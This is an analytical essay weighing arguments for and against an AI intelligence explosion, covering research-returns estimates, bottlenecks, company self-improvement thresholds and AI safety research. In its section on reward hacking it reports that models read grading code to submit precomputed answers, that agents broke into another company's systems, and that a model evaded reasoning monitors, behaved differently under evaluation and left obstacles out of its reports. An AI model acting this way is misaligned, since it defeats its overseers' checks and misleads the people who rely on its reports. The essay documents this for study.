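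Thorstad thinks AI researchers would have some advantage because they learn faster and remember more, but they would still face this problem. They would be searching the same stock of ideas as human researchers, and the difficulty comes from the subject being researched.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson include this difficulty in their model. It is tempting to think that if each improvement is harder than the last, progress must slow down, but that doesn't follow when each improvement also adds researchers. The outcome depends on which grows faster, the difficulty or the workforce. Suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling of its capability takes a year, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research done per month:

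| Effort each doubling needs, relative to the one before | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4 months | 4 weeks |
| 2 times | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3 times | 5 years | 38 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress still accelerates in the first row, where r is above 1. It fades in the last row, where r is below 1.

Thorstad's own example, chip improvement, belongs on the accelerating side. An eighteenfold rise in effort over about 21 doublings means that each doubling of chip capacity took only about 14% more effort than the one before. The number of human chip designers didn't double whenever chips improved, so progress was steady and took increasing effort. If the chips had been doing the research, and had done twice as much after each doubling, the same figures would have implied an explosion.

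AI software differs from chips, and estimates of its r are much less certain. But although the evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong, it can't refute either version of the hypothesis without an estimate of how fast they get harder. It counts very little against the weak version. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

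### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad takes his argument about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If an algorithm has ten parts that take equal time and engineers make nine of them instantaneous, it runs only ten times faster. More generally, if a fraction s of the work can't be sped up, the whole can run at most 1/s times faster. Thorstad expects self-improving AI to meet such obstacles. Algorithms may already be near the best achievable, and better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can speed up thousands of times overnight.

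He gives no measurement of how large the stubborn fraction is in AI research. Some evidence about bottlenecks comes from the wider economy. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues suggesting that slow innovation in some sectors has held back others that depend on them, which may explain part of the slowdown in productivity growth.

The arithmetic limits the strong claim. If a tenth of the work never speeds up, the work as a whole can speed up by at most a factor of ten, which is the factor the weak claim requires. Thorstad first says that bottlenecks would slow self-improvement, and later that a single one would be enough to "halt an intelligence explosion". His example supports only the first statement. If half of the work can't be sped up, however, the limit is a factor of two, and the weak claim also fails.

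A possible reply is that s isn't fixed. When thinking becomes cheap and experiments remain expensive, researchers can spend longer planning each experiment and run fewer of them. How far they can do this is an empirical question, and they will probably find it hardest to save on the computing power that experiments use. Of the reasons in Thorstad's paper, this one seems to threaten the weak claim most, though he offers the least data for it.

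Thorstad again uses chips as his example when he argues from physical limits. Packing more transistors into a given area makes them harder to power without overheating, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He infers that any way of improving AI will eventually run into similar limits.

Growth must eventually reach limits, which is a good reason to reject the infinities in Solomonoff's and Bostrom's equations but little evidence of how far away the limits are. A software-driven explosion would also use existing chips, so the difficulty of making smaller transistors wouldn't prevent it, although it could keep researchers from overcoming a shortage of computing power. The weak claim is doubtful only if AI software is already close to the best that present hardware can support, and the existence of limits doesn't show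 that it is.

### Whether twice the input gives twice the intelligence

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks that intelligence rises in proportion to the number of transistors must say that computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and explain what that means.

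This is a serious problem for Bostrom's argument, which works only if intelligence keeps pace with hardware. But as a general finding, it depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right scale for intelligence.

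Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizons, which came after his paper, do grow exponentially. But developers also used exponentially more computing power to achieve them, so the growth doesn't show that results keep pace with resources.

The better reply is to measure research output instead of intelligence. If engineers make a program twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies of it. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power, which is adjusted for better software. Giving one system twice as long to think often improves its answers only slightly, but two copies can work on two different problems.

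The assumption may fail for large numbers of copies. A thousand copies of one excellent engineer would share her blind spots, and much scientific progress comes from disagreement between people who think differently. But a company that hires a thousand human engineers has to accept weaker candidates as it goes, whereas every copy is as good as the original. The copies might also learn different specialisms. It seems plausible that ten copies would do close to ten times the work, but much less plausible that ten million would do ten million times the work. If so, this objection is a bigger problem for the strong claim, though it could weaken the feedback enough to matter for the weak one too.

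### Chollet: intelligence needs an environment

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body would not develop human abilities, and most of what a modern person can do comes from civilisation's accumulated tools and knowledge. He concluded that improving the brain alone would soon stop helping, because its surroundings would become the limit.

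Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute, answered that differences between brains still matter a great deal when the surroundings are the same. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, for example, do not learn physics. As Chollet says, a physicist also needs a civilisation, but an AI system built today has access to much of what ours has written down.

For AI research, the relevant environment is mostly code, papers, data and computers for running experiments. A company can supply large amounts of code and papers at once, but it can't do the same for experiments. Chollet's objection therefore largely becomes a version of the bottleneck argument, and likewise depends on how much of the work requires scarce equipment.

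Limited feedback from the environment is a further problem. Fisher and Severini report Acemoglu's argument that where nobody can easily tell a good outcome from a bad one, AI systems have to learn by imitating people, which won't produce better-than-human results. In AI research, it is easy to check outcomes such as whether a program runs faster or a model makes fewer errors, but harder to judge, for example, a choice of which line of research to pursue for the next two years. An AI system could improve quickly at work with clear outcomes and remain ordinary at the rest, which would limit the acceleration even with unlimited computing power.

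### Sixty years without validation

Some critics go further than Thorstad and say that the existing evidence counts against the hypothesis. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that sixty years after Good there were "exactly zero instances" of the phenomenon Good described. El Louadi reports that no system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement, that attempts made modest gains for a cycle or two and then stalled, and that human researchers had conceived every major new architecture since 2023.

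It is true that nobody had seen an intelligence explosion by November 2025, but most of the sixty years since Good made his argument provide very little evidence about whether one will happen. His argument concerns what would happen once a machine could design machines better than people can, and for nearly all of that time no machine could do useful AI research. Believers and sceptics alike would have expected to see no explosion during those years.

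The more recent evidence deserves more attention, but much of it is weak. For example, El Louadi says the gains of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models level off after two to four extra steps of reasoning. A model that reasons for longer about a question isn't redesigning itself, so this doesn't test recursive self-improvement.

A chart in El Louadi's paper shows AI progress since 2012 as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. He calculated the line from the growth of computing power and a 2020 formula relating computing power to a model's errors, not from measured performance, so it would have looked smooth even if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

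Another chart compares research spending with annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, however fast they are improving at other things.

His point about human researchers is better. If AI systems had been inventing the important new methods by 2025, that would have been good evidence for the automation claim, and he is right that people were still inventing them. But this kind of evidence can change quickly. Within a year, METR estimated a twofold acceleration inside Anthropic. That is well short of an explosion, but it is the kind of measurement El Louadi found missing.

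His paper is also inconsistent about whether the hypothesis can be falsified. He contrasts it with risks that meet the ordinary standard of falsifiability, but he also says that his two charts together refute its core mechanism, which would make it falsifiable. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) records a similar mixture among earlier critics, who called such claims speculative, empirically unsound and perhaps pseudo-scientific. Calling a claim empirically unsound means that the evidence is against it or missing, whereas calling it pseudo-scientific usually means that its supporters wouldn't let any evidence count against it.

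The first charge was fair for most of the hypothesis's history. The second applies to some supporters, but not to a forecast of what should happen as AI takes over research. If companies handed nearly all of their AI research to AI systems and progress was still only twice as fast a couple of years later, the weak claim would be wrong for that generation of systems. Partial automation provides earlier evidence, because the acceleration should increase as AI does more of the work.

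### Rival views of history

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, doubt that evidence of this sort is what really divides the two sides. They study the wider dispute over whether artificial general intelligence will transform society, and trace it to different beliefs about how technology develops over time. "Transformationalists" expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics" don't. Everyone in the dispute, they argue, has to answer three questions, and none of the answers is open to scientific proof:

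- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?
- Over what period can people sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovation accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration, and he later predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil traces an exponential curve from the Big Bang to a singularity in the mid-2040s. He says that each technology levels off in an S-curve, but another replaces it and the overall curve keeps rising. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks the overall curve is an S-curve too. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exponential, so both men can fit their curves to the same past data and still predict very different futures.

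Fisher and Severini also argue that this way of thinking persists in more cautious work. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on expert surveys instead, but about 68% of the respondents in the survey he used came from conferences run by the people who conducted it. These respondents may well have absorbed the view Bostrom was trying to avoid.

The claim that the three questions lie beyond scientific proof is less convincing when applied to intelligence-explosion forecasts. The first question is important to philosophers of mind, but the feedback loop depends on whether machines produce useful research, whatever they are called. The second is a serious problem for Kurzweil, whose curve covers the history of the universe, but much less of one for a forecast about the next few years at a few companies.

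As for the third, Fisher and Severini say that acceleration, steady growth and stagnation depend on whether innovations outpace the bottlenecks they must overcome. Economists try to measure something very close to this. Fisher and Severini themselves cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and present it as a problem for transformationalists.

Beliefs about history can also produce predictions that turn out wrong. Adams's deadline has passed. In the early 2000s, Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use it. He had called the prediction notional, and one miss doesn't refute every S-curve, but it shows that an argument about the shape of history can be checked when it includes a numerical prediction.

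Fisher and Severini are more convincing about the burden of proof. They conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy one because they must show that machine intelligence is achievable, that past patterns will persist and that progress will stay exponential. People's views of history affect how heavy they think this burden is. Someone who sees the rapid growth of the last two centuries as normal will find a further acceleration less surprising than someone who sees it as an anomaly that is about to end. Thorstad's judgement that the hypothesis is extraordinary partly reflects a choice between such views, which measurements of AI systems could not have settled in advance.

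The choice of starting odds matters most while evidence is scarce. Two people who start with odds of 1 in 100 and 1 in 5 can still agree on how strongly an observation would favour the hypothesis, and they can both revise their odds by the same factor if someone observes it.

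## Whether long-run forecasts compete with engineering work

People who give an intelligence explosion very different odds can still agree about what researchers should work on this year. Critics who call the forecasts a distraction think that taking them seriously harms more useful work. They may mean any of four things:

- Forecasts draw public attention away from harms that AI already causes.
- Forecasts draw money and talented people away from technical work.
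- Forecasters assume away obstacles that engineers know about.
- Forecasts serve the commercial interests of the people who make them.

Even an accurate forecast could take attention or money from something more urgent. A forecaster who ignores real obstacles will probably be wrong, whether or not the forecast affects anyone's budget. A forecaster's commercial interest doesn't by itself show that the forecast is false.

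### Public attention

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi compared how worried the groups were.

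The catastrophe headlines increased participants' concern about catastrophe, but their concern about present harms stayed high. If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, concern about present harms should have fallen, and the samples were large enough that a substantial drop would probably have shown up. Participants also worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

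The experiments measured what people felt shortly after reading a few headlines, so they can't rule out slower effects. They also tested stories about existential risk in general, and an intelligence explosion is only one possible source of such risk. But the experiments are direct evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, which its supporters had mostly asserted without testing.

They provide much less evidence about funding. Worrying about one risk need not make a person worry less about another, but money spent on one is unavailable for the other. A small number of companies, foundations and government agencies decide most AI research budgets, and they need not follow public opinion. Newspaper front pages and parliamentary time are also limited, so forecasts might displace present harms there even if they don't reduce people's concern about those harms.

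### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the complaint that long-run forecasts take effort away from engineering work. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison suggests that the problem is remote and that nobody can do much about it yet.

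Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the analogy as false in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He pointed out that nobody was seriously trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments were already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

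Russell's answer works better against the objection that the problem is too remote, since it is odd to dismiss an outcome that so many people are working to bring about, than against the objection that early work is useless. Engineers can design breathing equipment for Mars today because they know what lungs need and what the Martian atmosphere contains. In 2015, it was much less clear what the equivalent facts about very advanced AI would be, or what an engineer could usefully build.

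### From long-run worries to experiments

A year later, Amodei, Olah and four colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to show in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that there was engineering work to do. They observed that public discussion of AI accidents had mostly highlighted extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. They thought that people "need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise.

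They did not call the scenarios false, and they expected the underlying problems to become more important as AI systems gained more autonomy and worked in more complex environments. So they looked for versions of the long-run concern that researchers could study in existing systems.

They defined an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They then sorted accidents by what goes wrong in the design, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as their example:

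| What goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer chooses the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| The designer chooses the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Checking the true objective costs too much to do often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
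| The system learns badly or from poor data | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The system learns badly or from poor data | Distributional shift | Use habits from the office that are dangerous in a factory |

The discussion of side effects makes a vague worry precise enough to test. Suppose a robot gets a reward only for moving a box across a room. It will probably knock over any vase in its path, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. One solution is to penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start. But then it will also try to stop people from changing anything.

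A better solution is to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This no longer penalises changes that would have happened anyway. But doing nothing isn't always safe, for instance if the robot is already carrying something heavy. The result also depends on how engineers represent the room, because a spinning fan could count as either constant or always changing.

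They also considered penalising the robot for having too much influence, as measured by empowerment, a quantity from information theory. Empowerment is roughly the amount of information an agent's choice of actions can carry about its future state. But a robot that can press or not press a single button has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off power to a million homes.

None of these solutions works as it stands, as the authors acknowledged. They proposed a modest experiment in which an agent pursues a simple goal, such as moving a block, in a simulated environment full of vases that are rearranged each time. If the agent learns to avoid the vases without being explicitly told to, researchers can move on to real environments and then to completely different tasks.

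Research on reward hacking started further from engineering. Theorists had already described "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its reward signal, and the "delusion box", which lets an agent distort its perceptions so that it appears to be succeeding. Amodei and colleagues suggested building simulated worlds where such distortion could arise naturally, for example by letting an agent alter the light around it. Researchers could then test which training methods keep the agent working on the real task.

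"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed studying scalable oversight by training an agent to play Atari games while showing it the true score only occasionally. The agent would have to learn from signals that are easier to obtain, such as the score displayed on the screen. Researchers could make the test harder by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the true one.

Co-author Paul Christiano soon did something similar with Amodei and others. In 2017 they trained agents on Atari games and simulated robotics by asking people which of two short clips of the agents' behavior looked better. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did. Later versions of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, helped turn language models into useful chatbots.

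This history is hard to reconcile with the complaint that long-run concerns take talent away from technical work. Six researchers took some of their problems from speculative writing and turned them into experiments that ordinary machine-learning researchers could run, and one line of that work became commercially important. But this is a single, favourable case, so it can't show how much other speculation produced nothing useful, or what the six would otherwise have done.

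The paper's framework also leaves things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with real-world cases and looked for what existing frameworks don't adequately address. Because the 2016 categories follow the technical design process, they have no obvious place for a hospital that buys an unsuitable system or a regulator that never inspects it. Someone mainly concerned about present harms could therefore complain that engineers miss those harms too.

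### Reward hacking after ten years

Amodei and colleagues also forecast that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. They gave reasons but no numbers or dates. Agents see the world imperfectly, so designers have to reward a partial measure of success. Complicated systems have more exploitable bugs. A measure that usually tracks success can stop doing so when an agent optimizes hard for it, as when a robot rewarded for using cleaning products pours bleach down the drain.

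Another reason is that any reward has to be computed somewhere, such as in a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent with enough freedom to act could tamper with whatever computes it.

In 2016, agents were already exploiting glitches in video games, but the authors thought such problems in simple systems either might not occur or could be corrected without much harm. More serious examples came later. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had hacked its reward in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. On one task, which was to make a program faster, o3 found the answer the grading code had already calculated, then submitted it. The rate on a broader set of tasks was below 1%, possibly because o3 could read the whole scoring code only in the research tasks.

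The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face appears to be related. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the OpenAI agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Although understanding a scorer isn't the same as tampering with it, the agents broke into another company's systems while investigating how their success was measured, which is much closer to the theorists' old worries than to a glitch in a video game.

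"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed defences against reward hacking and acknowledged their limits. Capping the maximum reward can prevent some extreme strategies, but it won't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. A trip wire is a deliberate weakness that reveals whether an agent will exploit it, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise and avoid it while doing less obvious harm.

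That warning looks reasonable in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoting OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions matter because a manager who doesn't have time to check every result needs honest reports.

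The 2016 forecast has therefore held up well in its general direction, though it was easier to satisfy because it gave no numbers. Reward hacking also affects how likely an intelligence explosion is. If automated researchers improve their scores without improving the next model, the self-improvement loop will be weaker than it appears from their scores. Solving reward hacking may make AI systems both safer and better at automating research, which could bring an explosion closer even if the engineers doing the work never think about one.

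The best available staffing figure also concerns this kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the workweeks it documents for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. The company attributes this to new hires and existing researchers who moved over. So some people did leave other research, as the complaint about talent predicts, but they went into technical safety work, not forecasting. Growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that an actual failure brought more people into safety work than a forecast had. However, we can't tell from a percentage rise how many people are involved, and one company's records don't show how funding changed across the field.

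### Obstacles that engineers know

Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, later examined the complaint that forecasters ignore obstacles. His 2022 essay series *More Is Different for AI* described two ways of thinking about AI risk. People who take the engineering approach study existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or small but likely to grow. People who take the philosophical approach consider the limit of very advanced systems and readily use thought experiments such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine that pursues its goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything else.

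Steinhardt thought that engineers often see philosophers as confused, and that philosophers often see most engineering work as irrelevant to long-term safety. He started closer to the engineers but came to think both groups were mistaken.

The engineers are wrong to expect future systems to resemble present ones. Steinhardt took his title from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large systems can behave in ways their parts do not. Uranium, for example, sustains a nuclear chain reaction only when enough of it is packed together. Similarly, once language models were large enough, they could learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions, without anyone specifically training them to do so. Someone who had only extrapolated from smaller models would probably not have predicted this.

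Steinhardt argued that the philosophers undervalue data, since findings from existing systems often apply to later ones more widely than one would expect. He recommended using several reference points, including current AI, human beings and thought experiments, because none of them is reliable alone. Although he found no single approach satisfactory, he thought that an engineer who takes past surprises seriously should give thought experiments significant weight.

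His argument means that engineers' knowledge of obstacles is valuable but goes out of date. OpenAI's figures from 2026 illustrate both points. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded by themselves in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs its models. A forecaster who treats "AI research" as one task will miss that difference. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, estimated success rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, so an engineer would have been wrong to treat the March figure as a lasting obstacle.

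The complaint applies much more to Good's argument, which leaves such obstacles out, than to the paper by Chan and colleagues, which discusses them at length. Emergent abilities don't justify leaving the obstacles out. Larger systems can develop unexpected failures as well as unexpected abilities, and a new ability doesn't provide more computing power for experiments.

### Forecasts as thresholds in company rules

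The 2009 AAAI panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion. By 2025, three leading AI companies had included possible steps towards one in their safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities in advance and describe what the company should do if a model reaches them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also set thresholds for AI research. In simplified form, they are:

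| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automated AI research: either an agent better than human research scientists, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in effective training compute within one year |
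| Google DeepMind | Could significantly accelerate research at a leading AI company | Could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

The lower thresholds mostly concern the automation claim, while the higher ones come closer to compression. OpenAI's higher threshold includes a fivefold acceleration, so a year of progress at the 2024 rate would take about ten weeks. Anthropic's requires a twofold acceleration. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which counts better software as well as more computing power, had grown about 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace would mean growth of 35², or roughly a thousandfold, in a year. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic therefore bears on whether the company has crossed its own threshold. Google DeepMind wrote that full automation might enable "hyperbolic growth", which reaches infinity in finite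 time in Solomonoff's equations.

These thresholds improve on most earlier forecasts because they describe something people might observe. They also attach consequences to it. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company should stop developing a model that reaches Critical, the higher self-improvement level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Because the thresholds don't predict when, or even whether, a model will reach them, they are better understood as conditional plans.

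OpenAI's models reached the lower level, which the company calls High, in 2026. In July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, published on 17 November, states in passages quoted by Mowshowitz that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released externally. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the same ratings on 18 November.

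OpenAI used five tests to inform the decision:

- In Internal Research Debugging, the model reads the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and tries to find what went wrong.
- KernelGen 1P requires a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing one, with the same output.
- In NanoGPT, the model tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a given level of accuracy.
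- PostTrainBench Lite gives it a fixed budget of time and computing power to improve an already trained language model at a particular task.
- MLE-Bench Revised uses data from machine-learning competitions and ranks the model's predictions against reference solutions.

These are sensible tests of research engineering, but none directly measures whether a model is as useful as a mid-career colleague, so someone still has to judge how the scores relate to the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the tests don't give a great picture on their own, but are good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company. A model that can recognise evaluations might also perform differently when OpenAI is testing it. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra did this on some biological tests, though a fall in scores could have other causes.

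The rating also affected engineering work, as OpenAI increased its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation. Its threat analysis includes a model that alters evaluation code or results, plants weaknesses in research software, or misleads researchers about experiments. These actions could look like ordinary work and still compromise the safety measures for later models. This is similar to reward hacking, except that the damage would affect research that people rely on for later decisions.

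Cybersecurity is a clearer example of a threshold with consequences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in that category, a designation that required stronger safeguards before release. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

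In these cases, worry about future systems led engineers to test and build specific things. This is good evidence that forecasts and engineering can support each other, at least when a forecaster names a capability precisely. It isn't evidence that the forecast of an explosion is right, because a company can prepare for an event that never happens.

### Commercial interest

A High rating in self-improvement is a warning, but it is also evidence to investors and customers that a product is good at AI research. This lends some support to the complaint that forecasts benefit the people who make them. Dario Amodei, who in 2016 preferred practical problems to extreme scenarios, now runs Anthropic, one of the companies that could benefit.

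However, a company may also want to rate its models too low, because a higher rating brings extra safeguards, public scrutiny and possibly delays. Mowshowitz, who doubts that OpenAI's safeguards would be enough when it mattered most, still gave the company credit for admitting that Astra had reached High. OpenAI also reported that humans remained central to its research, and said its figures didn't mean it intended to pursue full recursive self-improvement. It reported failures too, which a company interested only in hype would probably have left out.

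Sceptics can have interests too. Ng worked for a company that was developing AI when he compared the risks to overpopulation on Mars, and Jensen Huang sells the chips that AI companies use. Both would have had reason to dislike public alarm or strict regulation. Good and Solomonoff had no AI products to sell when they made their forecasts.

It is therefore difficult to learn much about a forecast from its author's motives. Those motives matter most when only the author can see the evidence, as with many internal measurements at AI companies. OpenAI, for example, wrote the High threshold, chose the tests and decided that Astra had passed. An outside evaluator with access to the same model, logs and experiments could check that decision without guessing what OpenAI hoped to gain.

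## Returns to research effort as a measurable test

OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, but whether a capable model would set off an intelligence explosion also depends on how much each gain in AI helps produce the next. Economists have tried to measure this, first in whole economies and more recently in AI research.

### Nordhaus's economy-wide tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked whether ever-cheaper computing was about to make economic growth accelerate sharply. In his model, the answer depends on how easily information technology can replace the other things people buy and the other inputs firms use. If it replaces them easily, an approaching singularity should leave traces in national statistics:

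- Consumers spend a rising share of their money on the goods whose production improves fastest.
- Productivity growth speeds up.
- Wages grow faster.
- The prices of capital goods fall faster.
- The capital stock outgrows output by a widening margin.
- A rising share of income goes to the owners of capital.
- Information technology makes up a rising share of the capital stock.

US data failed the first five tests and passed the last two, but both shares were rising so slowly that a simple extrapolation put the acceleration around 2100.

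These are sensible tests of an explosion that spreads through the economy as it develops, but they could miss one that begins inside a few AI companies. Frontier companies employ only thousands of researchers, so even a tenfold rise in their output would barely raise national productivity until their products changed how other people worked.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate the "narrow" abilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. In their model, narrow abilities can accelerate while broad ones do not, for instance because other kinds of work lack good training data. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. The survey provides useful evidence about ordinary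 firms but almost none about AI research.

### The condition on r

To test the feedback claim directly, researchers usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas. Leaving out a constant, it is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · E^λ

Here S is the level of AI software, dS/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when effort increases, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues write A instead of S, but otherwise use the same notation.

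Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, which is E^λ divided by S^β. If the number of human researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls as software improves, because only S changes. Full automation alters this. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to S, and

growth rate = constant × S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next one. When effort grows steadily, software doubles r times each time cumulative effort doubles.

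Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 7.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2 years 5 months | 6 months | 3 weeks |
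| All ten doublings | 12 years 4 months | 5 years | 2 years 2 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, so one outer column shows a decade of slow progress and the other shows what most people would call an explosion. But their values of r are close enough that only a fairly precise estimate can distinguish them.

Whether progress speeds up depends on r, but how quickly it does so depends on λ − β. If r is 1.5 and λ is only 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the acceleration is much gentler. Confusingly, Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1 but otherwise generally has a different value.

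In the last column, the equation reaches infinity after about 29 months. Ord shows that this kind of growth requires the time for each cycle of the loop to shrink towards zero. The tenth doubling in the example would have to happen within three weeks, much less time than a long training run takes today. Developers would therefore need ways to improve a model without training a new one from scratch.

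Ord also points out that an equation about efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimating r from past progress

When software and effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For the chip figures that Thorstad cites, r is about 5.

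Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made similar estimates for three subfields of AI. They measured output by software efficiency, meaning how little computing power a system needs in training to reach a given level of performance. They measured effort by counting the papers published in each subfield, using the OpenAlex catalogue. The earlier studies they relied on gave only an average rate of software progress, without year-by-year figures, so they used Bayesian inference, starting from deliberately vague assumptions about the exponents and finding which values fitted the data.

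| Subfield | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |

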